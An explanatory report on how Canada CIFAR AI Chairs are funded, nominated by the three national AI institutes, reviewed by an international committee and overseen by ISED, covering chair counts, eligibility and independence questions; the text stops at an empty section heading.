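# How Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Are Nominated, Selected and Governed

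## What the chairs are and which bodies run the program

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a five-year, renewable research award for a professor who works on artificial intelligence at a Canadian university and belongs to one of the country's three national AI institutes. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent non-profit, runs the program with federal money. CIFAR says the program's goal is to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. The program began in 2017 as part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the federal government's first national strategy for AI. By May 2026 it supported 143 researchers in fields from drug discovery to autonomous vehicles.

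A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is an award that brings research money to a professor's university post. The university employs the professor, so the award is not itself a professorship with a salary and a place in a department, which is what "chair" often means in universities. In its evaluation of the funding, the federal department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED, 2022) listed the permitted uses: graduate students' pay and training, travel and publication costs, minor equipment, and a "salary supplement" for the chairholder, which implies a salary from another source.

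Some chairholders already teach at their university when they receive the award, and others arrive from abroad. David Meger and AJung Moon were already associate professors at McGill when they received their chairs, which McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* announced in November 2026. *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the University of Alberta recruited Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant from New York University, and that Russell Dinnage, a biologist, came to Alberta from Florida International University. For recruits like these, the award is harder to separate from the job, because the prospect of a chair can help a university make its offer. Hemmadi describes the chairs as helping institutes and universities pay for faculty and their labs, and people whom ISED interviewed called the money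 crucial to attracting researchers. Many of those interviewees helped run the program or received money from it, which ISED acknowledged as a source of bias.

### Who does what

ISED funds the program under a contribution agreement, a contract that ties federal money to stated purposes and requires CIFAR to report on its use. The Financial Administration Act requires ISED to evaluate the funding every five years. CIFAR administers the program and appoints the chairholders, whom the host universities employ as professors. Edmonton's Amii, Montreal's Mila and Toronto's Vector Institute, which are the three national AI institutes, nominate the candidates. An international committee of outside scientists, which ISED calls the International Scientific Advisory Council, evaluates the nominations before CIFAR decides.

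CIFAR was founded in 1982, long before the chairs were created. It runs long-term research programs that bring together researchers from many countries and disciplines, and it spent about $21 million a year on them between 2016 and 2021 (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). ISED helps fund these programs too, but under a separate agreement. Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Doina Precup, hold chairs and also have roles in one of these international programs, Learning in Machines & Brains. Their chairs are still paid for from the AI strategy's budget.

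According to ISED, 93% of the strategy's money went directly to the three institutes in the program's first years. CIFAR, which appoints the chairs, kept 7% for administration, coordination and a program on AI and society. The institutes nominate researchers and also distribute the chair money to them. Funding agreements between CIFAR and the institutes set out what chairholders may spend their awards on.

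A professor's location does not determine which institute they belong to. CIFAR's list of appointments in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) includes two professors at the University of British Columbia, Danica Sutherland, who belongs to Amii, and Jeff Clune, who belongs to the Vector Institute. Yuhong Guo, at Carleton University in Ottawa, belongs to Amii, about 2,800 kilometres to the west.

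### One appointment in outline

Linglong Kong's chair illustrates the selection process. Kong, who works on statistical machine learning and the analysis of brain-imaging data, already had a post at the University of Alberta when the process began. An institute, in this case Amii, then nominates the researcher, and international scientists review the nomination. Simpson reported in *CIFAR names first cohort of Artificial Intelligence Chairs* that the reviewers for the first group of chairs, in 2018, included researchers from Google's DeepMind and from Facebook.

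CIFAR appointed Kong in 2022 as one of eight new chairholders that year. BetaKit's *CIFAR appoints 8 new AI chairs* covered the announcement and described Kong as "joining Amii from the University of Alberta". Despite that wording, Kong did not leave the university, where CIFAR still listed Kong four years later. The appointment added the Amii affiliation, the title and five years of funding. In May 2026, before those five years could have run out, CIFAR renewed the chair, which adds another five-year term.

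Kong also held a Canada Research Chair, an award from an older and larger federal program with a similar name. The programs differ mainly in who nominates candidates. The Canada Research Chairs Program's *Nominate a Chair* explains that each university receives a set number of chairs, based on how much funding its researchers win from the three federal granting agencies, and nominates its own candidates to fill them. Universities have no such allotment of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and an AI institute makes the nomination.

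### Two rounds of federal money

The federal budget of March 2017 gave CIFAR $125 million for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. According to ISED, $86.5 million of this (69%) was intended for the chairs. The rest went to the institutes' other work, to training, and to research on the social consequences of AI. CIFAR recorded $66.1 million in revenue from ISED for the strategy over the four years to 2021, a little over half of the $125 million.

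The 2021 budget set aside $443.8 million for the second phase of the strategy. Of this, $162.2 million was for attracting and keeping academic researchers, according to The Logic's *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed pan-Canadian AI strategy*. Hemmadi gives $162.2 million as the sum that CIFAR administers, although BetaKit described CIFAR as responsible for implementing the whole $443 million. The second phase also had aims beyond research, including commercialization and technical standards.

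ISED's evaluation gives a slightly different figure for the renewal, $160 million for 2021 to 2031. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the evaluation's timeline states its sums in whole millions and both figures describe money that passes through CIFAR for the AI strategy over the same ten years. The $162.2 million figure is better to use because it is more exact.

The $86.5 million was for chairs alone, while the $162.2 million is a budget for academic talent and covers twice as many years, so the two figures don't show that spending on chairs nearly doubled. Spread evenly over ten years, $162.2 million is about $16 million a year, close to what CIFAR had been receiving for the whole strategy before 2021. The second round therefore extended the program more than it raised yearly funding. CIFAR had committed all of the $162.2 million by May 2026, when it put the last $24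 million into 42 new and renewed chairs, whose terms run to the end of the funding cycle in 2031.

### From 29 chairs to 143

Simpson, reporting on the first appointments, wrote that the 2017 strategy was meant to retain 50 researchers. The first cohort had 29 members at nine universities, who shared about $30 million. Fourteen held recruitment chairs, for researchers brought to Canada, and fifteen held retention chairs, for researchers the program helped keep there.

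The program exceeded its planned size within two years. ISED's records show 43 chairs in 2018–19 against a target of 46, 80 in 2019–20, which matched the target, and 105 on 31 March 2021 against a target of 85. The balance between the categories hardly changed, with 55 recruitment chairs and 50 retention chairs among the 105.

It is difficult to know whether the retained researchers would otherwise have left. In ISED's survey, 39 of the 52 chairholders who answered had considered a similar position outside Canada, and 17 of those 39 had also considered positions within the country. The risk of departure therefore seems real, but considering a job abroad is very different from taking one, and about half of the chairholders did not answer.

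Growth slowed after 2021. CIFAR counted 126 chairs in its 2024–2025 impact report, and Davidson gave the total as 143 on 21 May 2026.

| Date | Chairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, first cohort | 29 | Simpson |
| 2018–19 | 43 | ISED |
| 2019–20 | 80 | ISED |
| 31 March 2021 | 105 | ISED |
| 2024–25 | 126 | CIFAR |
| 21 May 2026 | 143 | Davidson |

These totals count sitting chairholders, so they don't show how many researchers joined or left. CIFAR named two new chairholders and renewed ten in October 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*). That December, it named five more in a list of eleven (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). The May 2026 list has 22 new names and 20 renewals. Adding these 29 new appointments to the earlier total of 126 gives 155, but the later total is 143. If the 126 dates from before October 2025, as the period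 of the impact report suggests, at least 12 chairs ended in the meantime. Researchers may have moved away, retired or not been renewed, but the totals don't show which.

Amii accounted for 32 of the 42 May appointments, including 20 of the 22 new ones, while Mila had five renewals and no new chairholder. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, told Hemmadi that the institute had particularly sought researchers from outside computer science who could bring AI into their own fields.

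CIFAR has made further appointments since then. On 16 October 2026, HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) reported six new chairs, including one for Portelance, an assistant professor at the school who works on language acquisition and belongs to Mila. Five weeks later, McGill also announced six new chairs, two of them at McGill. These are probably the same six, which would bring the total to about 149 if nobody has left since May. However, neither university gives a new total, and McGill's announcement includes the renewal of Timothy O'Donnell's chair, which was already on CIFAR's list in May. The last published count is still 143, which the government aims to raise to nearly 200 under AI for All, the successor strategy of June 2026, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*.

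## Who can be nominated, and how the institutes choose

University employment, AI institute membership and chair nomination are three separate decisions, although announcements often combine them. A university decides whom to employ, while an institute decides who its members are and which researchers to nominate, so a researcher can be a member without holding a chair. The Vector Institute's *Faculty Members* describes Colin Raffel as both a Faculty Member and a chairholder, but Hassan Ashtiani only as a Faculty Member.

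A researcher can be nominated without already belonging to an institute and join it by becoming a chair, as Linglong Kong seems to have done at Amii. When CIFAR named the first 29 chairs, Alberta Innovates wrote that the researchers "will be affiliated" with the institutes that nominated them.

### Which affiliation leads to a chair

Amii's main title for its researchers is Fellow. It seems to reserve this title for professors at the University of Alberta, and it nominates researchers elsewhere without it. When Amii (2024) announced two new chairs, it called Geoffrey Rockwell of the University of Alberta a Fellow but not Elina Robeva of the University of British Columbia. In a later announcement, it called Quinn Lee of the University of Alberta a Fellow but gave Angelica Lim of Simon Fraser University no Amii title.

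At Mila, the usual route is core academic membership. Matt Kusner of Polytechnique Montréal was a core member when CIFAR appointed him, according to Mila's *Professor Matt Kusner Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. Mila announced Foutse Khomh and Catherine Régis as associate members when they joined, and both now hold chairs. Mila may have made them core members before they received their chairs, so their cases don't show whether an associate member can be nominated. Universities can also propose people for membership. McGill told applicants for a different federal chair, in an advertisement circulated by CANSSI, that the person hired would be nominated as a core member of Mila.

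The Vector Institute has two levels of faculty, Faculty Members and Faculty Affiliates, and its chairholders are Members, the higher level. In 2022, Garth Gibson, then the institute's chief executive, described that year's new chairholders there as "both Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and Vector Faculty Members" (CIFAR, 2022). Members get desks for themselves and their labs, priority access to computing, and the right to supervise postdoctoral researchers at Vector. Affiliates have a fixed term and fewer resources. There are 57 Members and 136 Affiliates.

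Professors can apply to become Affiliates. In August and September 2026, the Vector Institute's *Vector Faculty Affiliate Open Call* offered about 20 three-year places to faculty at Ontario institutions, with no mention of a chair. But Affiliates can become Faculty Members. The institute promoted 13 in 2025, including Ashtiani.

### Who decides inside an institute

Vector has published the most about its decisions. Its president chooses the Affiliates on the advice of the research director and a committee of Faculty Members, according to the Vector Institute's *Faculty Affiliates form an integral part of the Vector community*. Partner universities can hire jointly with Vector or put forward people they hope to hire, for either level, according to the institute's *Academic Partnerships*. The people hired in one such joint search, for three posts at the University of Toronto, would be "eligible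 for nomination" as chairs, according to BetaKit's *Vector Institute, U of T ‘redouble efforts,’ invest in new deep learning*.

The Vector Institute's 2022 job posting *Manager, Research Services* mentions recruitment and hiring committees, formal agreements with partner universities, and a manager who deals with CIFAR on nominations. A later Vector posting, *Scientific Director*, makes the director responsible for negotiating with candidates and reviewing faculty committees' recommendations. Neither posting identifies who approves chair nominations. Amii and Mila do not appear to have published any account of how they choose their nominees.

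### Eligibility

CIFAR's page on the program has no eligibility rules, application form or deadline. University research offices often circulate such rules, but the University of Guelph's *Vector Institute Vector Faculty Affiliate Open Call* covers Vector's Affiliate places, not the chairs. Readers have to infer the terms used in practice from job advertisements and from the people CIFAR has appointed.

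A chairholder needs an academic post. Mila describes the recipients as "affiliated university professors", and chairholders who work in hospitals, such as Anna Goldenberg at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, also have university affiliations. Chairs do not appear to be limited by career stage. Lim was an assistant professor and Kusner an associate professor when they received theirs. Richard Sutton, whose chair CIFAR renewed in May 2026, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Amii's chief scientific advisor.

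Chairs work in a wide range of fields. Lee works in a psychology department, and the five chairs that CIFAR announced with Robeva's covered subjects including mathematics, digital humanities, health care and ethical AI. When the University of Alberta advertised for prospective chairholders, it accepted fundamental advances either in AI or in how a discipline applies it.

CIFAR's description of the program includes no citizenship requirement, and excluding foreigners would defeat the aim of recruiting abroad. Immigration rules can still affect hiring, which comes before nomination. The University of Alberta told applicants that it would give priority to Canadians and permanent residents and consider others if it found no suitable candidate among them.

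People with jobs in industry can hold chairs. CIFAR's *AI talent in Western Canada grows* (2021) reported that two new chairholders, Neil Burch and Marlos Machado, held posts at both DeepMind and the University of Alberta. CIFAR now lists Roger Grosse with Anthropic, Sanja Fidler with NVIDIA and Joelle Pineau with Cohere, though some chairholders may have taken such jobs after their appointment. People ISED interviewed said that one of the program's attractions was the chance to hold a joint post with industry.

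### Research on AI safety and policy

Researchers who work on AI policy are eligible. Their work falls under the responsible use of AI, which was a priority of the federal strategy's second phase, along with health, energy, the environment and fundamental science, according to BetaKit. The eight researchers appointed in October 2022 included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance. In May 2026 CIFAR gave a chair at the University of Alberta to Blair Attard-Frost, whom Hemmadi calls "a prominent voice in Canadian AI policy debates".

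AI safety is not a separate priority area, but it fits most naturally under responsible use. David Duvenaud, who works on safety at the University of Toronto, had his chair renewed the same month Attard-Frost received one.

It is less clear how much the priorities help a candidate, because CIFAR has not published any weighting for them. They are also so broad that few AI researchers would fall outside all five. "Fundamental science" alone could cover most machine learning research. The list is therefore good evidence that policy scholars can be nominated, but it does little to show that they have an advantage over other candidates.

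### The University of Alberta's cohort hire

In 2023 the University of Alberta and Amii announced a plan to recruit 20 professors. Amii would contribute $30 million over five years from the federal money it received through CIFAR. According to the University of Alberta's *U of A and Amii usher in a new wave*, the recruits would also become Amii Fellows, making them "eligible for appointment" as chairs. The plan focused on health, energy and Indigenous initiatives, and a private foundation helped pay for two of the health posts.

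The University of Alberta's *Tenure-Track Positions in Artificial Intelligence Applied to Science, Healthcare, or Society* (2024) advertised 21 posts closely tied to the chairs. The university asked for research potential "strong enough for a promising nomination as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair", shown mainly through publications in leading journals or conferences, and said that Amii would nominate the successful candidates. Applicants sent a CV, one publication, statements on their research, teaching and approach to equity, and the names of three referees, preferably including at least one who could judge their expertise in AI.

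Hiring and nomination had in effect become one process. Those reading the applications had to judge both whether an applicant would make a good professor and whether CIFAR's reviewers were likely to approve them. Under the terms of the advertisement, the person the university chose would then be nominated.

Amii's *Now Hiring* promised the fellowship with the job, but the chair's research money only "if your nomination is successful". CIFAR's reviewers could therefore reject the nomination without affecting the professor's employment. The new professor would then miss out on at least five years of research funding, and the university would be left with someone it had hired partly for their prospects of winning it.

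By May 2026 the campaign had brought in 25 researchers, five more than first planned. "Some" of them had also become chairholders, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign*. CIFAR named 15 new chairholders at the university that month but didn't identify which of them came through the campaign. Even if all 15 did, the other ten recruits either received chairs at another time or had none. The reviewers may have turned down some of the recruits without chairs, or Amii may not have nominated them yet. We can't calculate a success rate without the number of nominations.

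In this campaign, the university and Amii did most of the selecting before the international review. They could compare applicants, while CIFAR's reviewers would see only the people already hired. The reviewers could judge whether each hire met an international standard, but not whether a stronger applicant had been turned down.

### Recruitment and retention chairs

A chair counts as recruitment or retention depending on where the researcher was working, so a Canadian returning from abroad would presumably count as a recruit. Interviewees told ISED that some expatriates had returned because of the opportunities at the institutes. Alberta's Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant fit the recruitment category, while McGill's David Meger and AJung Moon fit retention.

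In March 2021, 50 of the 105 chairs were retention chairs, although The Logic described the strategy's first phase as focused solely on recruiting researchers. ISED reports yearly targets for the total number of chairs but not for recruitment or retention separately, so the roughly even split is not evidence that CIFAR was filling a quota.

CIFAR's recent announcements divide chairholders into new and renewed instead. A new chairholder may have worked in Canada for years, so the 22 announced in May 2026 did not necessarily all come from abroad. According to University Affairs, one aim of the planned growth to nearly 200 chairs is to bring people into the country, and the older categories would show how far it does so.

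### How the institutes share the places

The list that Davidson published in May 2026 gives each chairholder's institute and university.

| Institute | New | Renewed | Total | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amii | 20 | 12 | 32 | Alberta 24, British Columbia 4, Simon Fraser 2, Carleton 1, Regina 1 |
| Mila | 0 | 5 | 5 | Montréal 3, McGill 1, Polytechnique Montréal 1 |
| Vector Institute | 2 | 3 | 5 | Toronto 4, British Columbia 1 |
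| All | 22 | 20 | 42 | Nine universities |

One university received 24 of the 42 places. CIFAR has not published a formula for dividing chairs among the institutes, but they do not get equal shares of each round. All five new chairs in June 2021 were at Amii (Davidson, 2021), and seven of the eight in October 2022 were at Vector.

Amii's large share in 2026 is partly due to timing. Its hiring campaign had just finished, and some of its earlier chairs were due for renewal. Machado and Danica Sutherland, for example, received their chairs five years earlier, in June 2021. Each institute could still have a fixed share over a longer period, since the chair money passes through the institutes under their agreements with CIFAR, but one round isn't enough to tell.

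According to ISED, each institute has a group of main partner universities and can also bring in researchers from outside its region. Sandra Zilles, at the University of Regina, belongs to Amii, which has chairholders across Western Canada. Yuhong Guo of Carleton University, in Ontario, holds a chair through Amii even though Vector is closer and Guo is one of its Faculty Affiliates.

British Columbia has no national institute, and both Amii and Vector have chairholders at the province's largest university. Jeff Clune is a Vector Faculty Member there, which shows that Vector does not require its Faculty Members to work in Ontario, although it does require this of its Affiliates. No published rule determines which institute should nominate a professor whom both would accept.

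### Women among the chairholders

In 2019–20, 19% of chairholders were women and 68% were men, according to ISED. Another 13% had not stated their gender and 1% preferred not to say (the figures are rounded). Women made up about 22% of those who stated their gender. The true share could have been as high as 33% if everyone who didn't state their gender was a woman, which is unlikely.

ISED considered the figure consistent with research on the field as a whole. Women made up 27.8% of university enrolments in mathematics and computer and information sciences in 2018–19, and interviewees said that institutions competed hard for a small pool of candidates from underrepresented groups. Both factors would apply under any method of selection, so the figure is little evidence of whether the institutes overlook women when they nominate. Judging that would require data on the gender of the people they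 considered, which is not available.

The evaluation recommended collecting equity data more consistently. CIFAR's program page now links to a statement on data collection but gives no newer figures, and CIFAR does not appear to have published a later breakdown for the chairs.

### Arguments for and against nomination by the institutes

The institutes help universities recruit the researchers they nominate, and many institute members work in the same fields. The institutes can therefore judge a candidate's research, and whether the candidate is likely to come, better than a national office working only from written applications could.

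An institute's nomination can also help a university compete for researchers early. CIFAR and the institutes told the government in July 2025 that researchers start looking for posts nine to twelve months in advance, according to paNOW's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026). They added that chairholders had already left for ETH Zurich, MIT and Elon Musk's company xAI. An institute that takes part in the hiring can promise a nomination in the job advertisement, as Amii did. This advantage is limited because the candidate still has to wait for the review, and CIFAR does not publish how long that takes.

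The main objection is that researchers cannot nominate themselves to CIFAR. This is a minor problem for someone looking for a job, since the Alberta posts were open to applicants from anywhere. It matters more for a professor settled at a university with weak links to the institutes. That professor must first attract an institute's interest, and the only regular open call, at Vector, is for a status that does not come with a chair.

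The institutes also benefit when their nominees succeed. Each successful nominee brings an institute federal money, students and reputation, and in Alberta Amii had already helped pay for the hiring. Review by outside scientists is the main safeguard, but it protects against weak nominees much better than against favouritism among strong ones, because the reviewers do not see the people an institute passed over. CIFAR is not a wholly detached judge either, since its *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* describes it as working "in close partnership" with the institutes in naming chairs.

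Critics can also point to the concentration of chairs around Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. In their July 2025 letter, CIFAR and the institutes counted 126 chairs at 17 universities in six provinces, which shows that the program reaches well beyond those cities. But the letter was a request for more money, and the count doesn't show how evenly the chairs are spread. In May 2026, nine universities shared 42 places, with more than half of them at one university.

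Some of this concentration is deliberate, because the strategy aimed to build up AI research in three major centres. Open applications might not reduce it much. ISED's review of the literature found that smaller institutions are often at a disadvantage in funding competitions, so a national contest could favour the same large universities. Letting professors apply directly would help individuals the institutes have missed more than it would spread chairs across the country.

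## Who reviews nominations, who appoints, and who oversees CIFAR

An international committee reviews nominations, but it can only recommend candidates to CIFAR. ISED oversees the funding but does not choose who receives it. Other committees advise on CIFAR's wider AI work or on federal AI policy. They are easily mistaken for part of the selection process because some of their members hold chairs.

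| Body | Part in the chairs program |
|---|---|
| International Scientific Advisory Committee | Evaluates nominations and recommends appointments |
| CIFAR's board of directors | Decides on the recommendations, under the 2018 arrangement |
| National Program Committee | Probably advises on training and events, with no known part in selection |
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | Advises the federal government, with no known part in selection |
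| ISED | Funds CIFAR, monitors its progress and evaluates the results |

### The review committee

On 9 February, CIFAR (2018) named the first members of the International Scientific Advisory Committee. They would evaluate the institutes' nominations, recommend appointments to CIFAR's board of directors, and advise on the AI strategy as a whole. The committee could only advise, and the board made the final decision, so BetaKit's *CIFAR announces advisory committee overseeing national AI strategy* overstated the committee's power.

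Shirley Tilghman, president emerita of Princeton University, chaired the committee. The other members were Jennifer Chayes of Microsoft Research, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Google Cloud, Antoine Petit of the French national research agency CNRS, Sebastian Seung of Princeton, and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. CIFAR's announcement gives the number of members as seven but lists these eight. Chayes may have joined late, because the text includes Google, DeepMind and Facebook among members' employers but not Microsoft.

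The committee reviewed the nominations for the first 29 chairs, according to Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*. CIFAR presented the new chairholders at the strategy's annual meeting, scheduled for 3 December 2018, less than ten months after the reviewers were named. The review itself may have taken much less time, since the institutes could have submitted their nominations late in the year.

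CIFAR also said in February 2018 that it would recruit at least half of the chairholders from outside Canada. The roughly even split between recruitment and retention chairs was close to that target, but it is unclear whether the reviewers had to take it into account.

### Whether the 2018 procedure still applies

The committee continued after the first round. CIFAR (2019) thanked its members in an annual report on the strategy, and ISED interviewed members for its 2022 evaluation. ISED wrote that the institutes nominate candidates and CIFAR approves them, but did not specify whether the board still made the decision.

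More recent descriptions are no clearer. Neither CIFAR's page on the chairs nor CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* mentions the committee. *Canada's AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Sandusky, 2023) mentions a "rigorous panel review" that preceded the first renewals but does not identify the panel.

Nominations are almost certainly still reviewed in some form, since Amii warned job applicants that theirs might not succeed. CIFAR does not appear to have announced any change to the 2018 procedure. It is much less certain who the reviewers are now. The committee had the same eight members in September 2018, but they have probably not all stayed for eight years.

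### What the reviewers assess

In 2018, CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* set out brief criteria for the chairs. Successful nominees would be leaders in their field of AI research or, if early in their careers, would have shown the potential to lead. Their expertise also had to match the nominating institute's research priorities.

According to the same page, if a university wanted a chair for one of its professors, its vice-president of research could contact Elissa Strome, the strategy's executive director, who would put the university in touch with the appropriate institute. Only an institute could make the nomination.

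These criteria leave a lot to the reviewers' judgment, because CIFAR did not define leadership or say how to measure it. An outside reviewer in Princeton or Amsterdam has little basis for disputing that a nominee fits an institute's priorities, because the institute sets those priorities and has already decided that the nominee fits them. The reviewers probably contribute most by assessing the nominee's research.

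Assessing nominees has become harder as chairholders' fields have become more varied. Most of the 2018 members worked in machine learning or related fields, so they could assess a reinforcement learning specialist from their own knowledge. They would have found it harder to assess Blair Attard-Frost's work on AI policy or Geoffrey Rockwell's work in the digital humanities. CIFAR may have added members or consulted specialists for such cases, but its program descriptions don't mention either.

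Those descriptions also leave out most of the practical details:

- **Nomination file:** CIFAR does not list the documents an institute must submit. The documents that the University of Alberta asked applicants for were requirements for the job.
- **Outside referees:** It is unclear whether anyone beyond the committee assesses a nominee.
- **Meetings:** CIFAR gives no schedule for the committee, and it announces appointments at irregular intervals.
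- **Conflicts of interest:** CIFAR does not explain when a reviewer must withdraw from a case.
- **Research security:** CIFAR's website has a section on this subject, which concerns the protection of sensitive research from theft or misuse. Its accounts of the chairs do not mention a security check before appointment.

When CIFAR announces new chairs, it names the successful nominees but does not say how many people were nominated or refused, so it is difficult to tell how much the review affects the outcome. The institutes in effect choose the chairholders if the committee approves nearly everyone, but they have to consider the committee's standards when deciding whom to nominate if it regularly turns people down. Even a low refusal rate would be ambiguous, because the institutes might be nominating only candidates they were sure would pass.

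It makes sense to keep the names of unsuccessful nominees private, because a public refusal could damage a researcher's career. Publishing yearly totals, however, would show how selective the review is without identifying anyone, except perhaps in very small rounds.

### The board and the executives

The board of directors governs CIFAR. Under the board, the president runs the organization and the executive director runs the AI strategy. Alan Bernstein was president when the chairs began, and Stephen Toope was president when CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) appeared. Strome was executive director by February 2018 and still was in May 2026.

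CIFAR does not explain in its accounts of the program how it chooses its directors or how they handle the committee's recommendations. The directors might vote on each nominee, approve a whole list at once, or leave the decision to Toope or Strome. Delegation would not be surprising, since the board also governs many international research programs. ISED says that CIFAR approves the nominees, which is consistent with any of these arrangements.

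ISED reported that CIFAR had renewed the board's membership with a focus on equity and diversity. By 2021, 60% of CIFAR's directors and senior managers combined identified as women or non-binary. ISED did not report whether any directors had ties to the three institutes, which would matter more for the chairs.

### Two committees that are easily confused with the reviewers

According to CIFAR, at least four chairholders sit on the National Program Committee: Angel Chang, Alona Fyshe and Marlos Machado of Amii, and Guillaume Lajoie of Mila. If this committee selected chairholders, its members would judge their colleagues' nominations and perhaps their own renewals.

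There is no sign that the National Program Committee reviews nominations. CIFAR's 2019 report thanked the committee separately from the scientific reviewers, and ISED listed the two as separate groups of interviewees. The committee shares its name with the National AI Program, the part of the strategy that includes summer schools, grants and the chairholders' annual meeting. It most likely advises on those activities, which chairholders would be well placed to discuss. This is an inference from the name, because CIFAR's pages on the chairs and the strategy do not define the committee's role.

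The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence is a federal body, separate from CIFAR. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes it as advising the government on building Canada's strengths and global leadership in AI. That description includes no role in appointing chairholders.

The council includes many of the people who run the program. The Logic reported that Strome and the heads of all three institutes would keep their seats when the government added more business members. ISED's *Member biographies* also lists Yoshua Bengio, who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. These members are well placed to argue for a larger program, but nominations do not appear to pass through the council.

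### How ISED oversees CIFAR

ISED monitors CIFAR's plans and progress under its contribution agreements with CIFAR. The institutes answer to CIFAR for the chair money under their own funding agreements, and CIFAR answers to ISED.

CIFAR reports its results against agreed targets, some of which were too low to be informative. Chairholders were expected to take part in five international policy consultations by March 2023, and they had reported 118 by 2021. They had also given 465 media interviews against a target of 50. The target for the number of chairs was more demanding, and CIFAR narrowly missed it in 2018–19. None of these figures measures how well the chairs were selected.

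ISED's Audit and Evaluation Branch carried out the 2022 evaluation itself, covering April 2016 to March 2021. It reviewed documents, research literature and program data, and conducted five case studies, including one of each institute. It also held 31 interviews, including with CIFAR's managers and directors, ISED's program managers, the institutes, universities and members of the review committee. Its survey had a 30% response rate, with 52 responses from chairholders and 167 from people in CIFAR's international programs.

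Of the 52 chairholders, 39 (75%) agreed that the AI strategy helps attract highly qualified people to Canada, and 38 (73%) agreed that it helps keep them there. These opinions cover the whole strategy, including the chairs, and come from people it pays. Even so, about a quarter did not agree, though some of them may have been neutral.

ISED acknowledged bias among interviewees with a stake in the programs. To reduce it, ISED promised them confidentiality and compared their answers across groups and with other evidence. Comparing groups helps less when most of the groups have a stake in the programs.

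The evaluation concluded that CIFAR's funding model was efficient. Interviewees thought that CIFAR's small AI team coordinated the institutes well and that ISED's oversight was appropriate, and they suggested no alternative model. Most of the numerical evidence concerned CIFAR's other work. Only researchers in the international programs compared CIFAR's processes with those of direct government funding, and the administrative cost calculation excluded the AI strategy. For the chairs, the finding therefore depends mainly on interviews with people connected to the program.

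ISED recommended better data on publications, because some researchers in the international programs had reported implausibly high numbers and joint papers had been counted more than once. It also recommended that CIFAR create more opportunities for underrepresented groups and collect equity data consistently. Neither recommendation dealt with how CIFAR selects chairholders. ISED evaluated the need for the funding, its results and its efficiency, so it did not test whether the reviewers had chosen the strongest candidates.

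ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* has since examined the strategy's second phase, producing 12 findings and three recommendations. One of its questions was whether the funding model suited both research talent and commercialization. Its first finding was that the second phase and its funding were "foundational" for Canada's competitiveness and innovation in AI. This finding covers the whole strategy, not the chairs alone.

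### How independent the selection is

Bernstein said in 2018 that the international committee would "ensure that we are appointing the very best people". The case for trusting the committee is that its reviewers work abroad, CIFAR's board is separate from the institutes, and the department that funds the chairs does not choose who gets them.

The evidence is strongest on the department's role. ISED's account of the process includes no step at which a minister or official selects individual professors. The government still influences the program through its budget and broad research priorities.

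CIFAR is only partly independent of the institutes. It is a separate organization and can refuse their nominations, but it shares their interest in the program's growth. Hemmadi reported that CIFAR and the institutes jointly asked the government in July 2025 for another $186 million to extend the program to 2036. A run of refused nominations would have made that request harder to defend. Senior figures at the institutes also hold chairs, including Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, whose chair CIFAR renewed in May 2026. CIFAR was therefore deciding on an award to a leader of one of its partners, though this doesn't mean the renewal was undeserved.

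The 2018 reviewers worked mainly outside Canada, although Chayes's responsibilities at Microsoft included a laboratory in Montreal. But four of the eight had other roles at CIFAR. Petit was on its research council, and LeCun, Seung and Welling were in Learning in Machines & Brains, the CIFAR program to which Bengio and some other chairholders also belong.

Company ties were even more common. By September 2018, CIFAR listed six of the eight members as holding posts at technology companies: Microsoft, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, Samsung and Qualcomm. ISED's evaluation later named Microsoft, Google, Samsung and Facebook as strategic partners in the institutes' research. At least by the time of that evaluation, some reviewers were therefore assessing nominees from institutes that worked with their own employers.

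These ties are not evidence that any reviewer acted improperly. In 2018 many of the people best able to judge machine learning research worked for large companies, and CIFAR had supported the field for decades, so a committee without such ties might have been less expert. The usual solution is for reviewers to declare their ties and withdraw from cases that involve them. CIFAR may well require this, but it does not mention it in its public accounts of the committee, so outsiders cannot check the most important safeguard.

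## What chairholders receive, how long it lasts and how it is renewed

Chairholders receive five years of research money, which ISED says covers graduate students, a salary supplement, administrative costs and minor equipment. ISED does not mention a limit on any of these uses, and CIFAR does not appear to have published the funding agreements that set them out.

ISED reviewed spending at one unnamed institute from January 2019 to March 2021. The institute spent 42% of the money on graduate students and 40% on salary supplements for professors. ISED took this as confirmation that much of the funding supports students. The large share for salary supplements makes sense for a program that competes with foreign employers. The other two institutes may have divided their money differently.

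In practice, the categories seem fairly broad. Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal told CIFAR that the chair had paid for a postdoctoral researcher, a type of post not on ISED's list. Liam Paull, at the same university, called the funds "unrestricted" when describing the freedom to explore different ideas, so the word probably refers to research topics rather than types of expense. In the same interviews, which Brooks published in October 2025, David Rolnick of McGill said the money had supported students in "high-risk harder-to-fund areas".

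For most chairholders, the award is only part of their lab's budget. In ISED's survey, 43 of 51 also had money from the federal granting agencies.

### How the money reaches a researcher

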